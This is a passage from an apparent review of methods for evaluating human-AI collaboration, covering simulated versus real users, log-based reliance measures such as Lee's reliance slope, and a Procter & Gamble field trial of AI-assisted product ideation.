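| **Simulated patient with chatbot** | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| **Real person with chatbot** | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

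The simulated patients also varied far less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. How often they named conditions correctly in a scenario was unrelated to how often real people did, so their results could not be used to predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

Training simulated users on real behaviour can help. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on their participants' conversations and tested it on new questions. Before training, it made too few human-like mistakes, and its results correlated with real users' results at about 0.4. After training, the correlation was 0.63 for people using GPT-4o and 0.65 for people using Llama. However, Llama's accuracy without any user already had a correlation of 0.61, so the trained simulator added very little and the untrained one was worse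 than using no simulated user.

Other studies give better reasons to use simulation. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a human partner carries out a task in a virtual environment with an AI assistant's help. Success rates were close whether language models or three real participants played the human partner. Three people cannot represent users in general, and they worked in the same virtual environment as the models. Still, simulation may work better when people mainly carry out a task than when they have to explain what they want.

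*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that simulation correctly predicted that methods for learning a user's preferences would beat a simple baseline. But the simulated users exaggerated their preferences, which made the methods look better than they were. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to train assistants with one simulated user and test them with others. Doing this revealed a weakness that also appeared in a study with real people.

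Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated users for comparing many agents quickly. They advise evaluators to then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and to report whether the agents rank in the same order. This is reasonable if the people in the smaller test resemble the eventual users.

Their study also casts doubt on the benchmark's automatic scoring, which checks whether the shop's or airline's records end up exactly as expected. Of the conversations scored as failures, people judged 71% to be successful. Of those scored as successes, they judged 33% to be failures or only partly successful. Some of these judgments may be wrong, because customers cannot see the records. But the automatic scoring also counts an agent as failing when it solves the problem in an unexpected way.

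### Reading the activity logs

An advantage of logs is that they come from real people doing the work. Lee proposes using them, rather than the AI's accuracy or the person's stated trust, to judge whether a person and an AI are ready to work together. For each case, the log would record the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the person's final answer, the time of each step and, once known, the right answer. Some measures also need the person's stated confidence.

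Lee derives four groups of measures from these records. The first covers results, such as the team's gain over each partner and its distance from the ceiling. The second covers how people use the AI, including how often they accept its mistakes and how long they take to decide. The third covers harm, such as right answers that people abandon after seeing the AI's and failures to refer risky cases to someone else when the rules require it. The fourth covers learning, or whether these patterns improve, persist between sessions and survive a change of task or AI version.

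The central measure of use is the reliance slope:

slope = (share of the AI's right answers that the person ends up agreeing with) − (share of its wrong answers that they end up agreeing with)

A higher slope is supposed to mean better judgement about when to follow the AI. In the running example, it does separate the three people who each get 780 cases right. But it gives a strange result for a fourth person, who never looks at the AI's answers:

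| | Cases right | Agrees when AI is right | Agrees when AI is wrong | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the AI** | 700 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| **Stubborn person** | 780 | 85% | 50% | 35 points |
| **Middling person** | 780 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| **Deferential person** | 780 | 97.5% | 100% | −2.5 points |

The person who ignores the AI has a better slope than the middling person, despite getting 80 fewer cases right, because the formula counts every case in which the person's answer matches the AI's, even if the AI had no influence. People who ignore the AI but are usually right themselves tend to agree more with its right answers than with its wrong ones.

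Other measures in Lee's proposal correct for this by comparing each person's first and final answers. The middling person changes 120 wrong answers to right ones and 40 right answers to wrong ones, while the person who ignores the AI changes none. An evaluator should therefore not use the slope alone to decide who is ready.

Lee presents the framework as a starting point that still needs testing in each field, and reports no data on whether people who score well go on to work more safely. The framework also sets no score at which someone counts as ready.

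The measures need both the person's answer before seeing the AI's and the correct answer, but most ordinary logs have neither. Few products ask people to answer first, and adding this step may change how they use the AI's advice. The correct answer may arrive months later or never. Lee suggests checking a sample of cases or using substitutes such as how often people disagree with the AI, but a fall in disagreement, like a fall in interventions, is hard to interpret.

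Logs also record actions without the reasons for them. If a CoSLR user waits four minutes before approving a summary, they may have been reading the cited papers or taking a phone call. If a doctor rejects the AI's diagnosis because she noticed something about the patient that nobody had entered into the computer, the log will show only the rejection. Logs also cannot show whether people are losing the ability to do the work alone, unless the system records people's answers before they see the AI's or sometimes withholds the AI.

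### Trials in the workplace

The most expensive test is to randomly assign people to work with or without AI in their own jobs. A leading example is *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), a preregistered field experiment. According to its 2025 working paper, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for new products. Some worked alone and others worked in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. Half of each group had an AI tool based on GPT-4.

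Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how much better each group did than people working alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | baseline | 0.37 standard deviations |
| **Two people** | 0.24 standard deviations | 0.39 standard deviations |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to a person with AI made almost no difference on average, but pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth. People with AI also finished sooner and reported more positive feelings about the work.

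The tool seemed to provide some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. Technical specialists working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial specialists commercial ones, but both proposed a more balanced mix when they used AI. A trial with online workers could hardly have shown this, because the finding depended on people with years of experience in different parts of the same company.

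The choice of baseline matters here as much as in the laboratory. The experiment had no AI-only group, so it shows augmentation but cannot show complementarity. It also covered only a single day, so it did not test what happens to a company's expertise if specialists stop working with one another. Its averages are therefore not enough for a manager to conclude that one person with AI can replace a pair.

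There is also no known right answer when people propose new products. The experts could judge which proposals looked promising but not which products would sell, so nobody could count how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. Researchers can count this in a laboratory experiment because they know the right answers and can plant errors. They can also record what each partner would have done alone and change one feature of the AI at a time.

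In a workplace, people know their field, have colleagues to consult and care about the result. Any of these could change how carefully they check the AI. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had none of their own files at risk, and measuring how much that mattered would require a trial in which people have something to lose.
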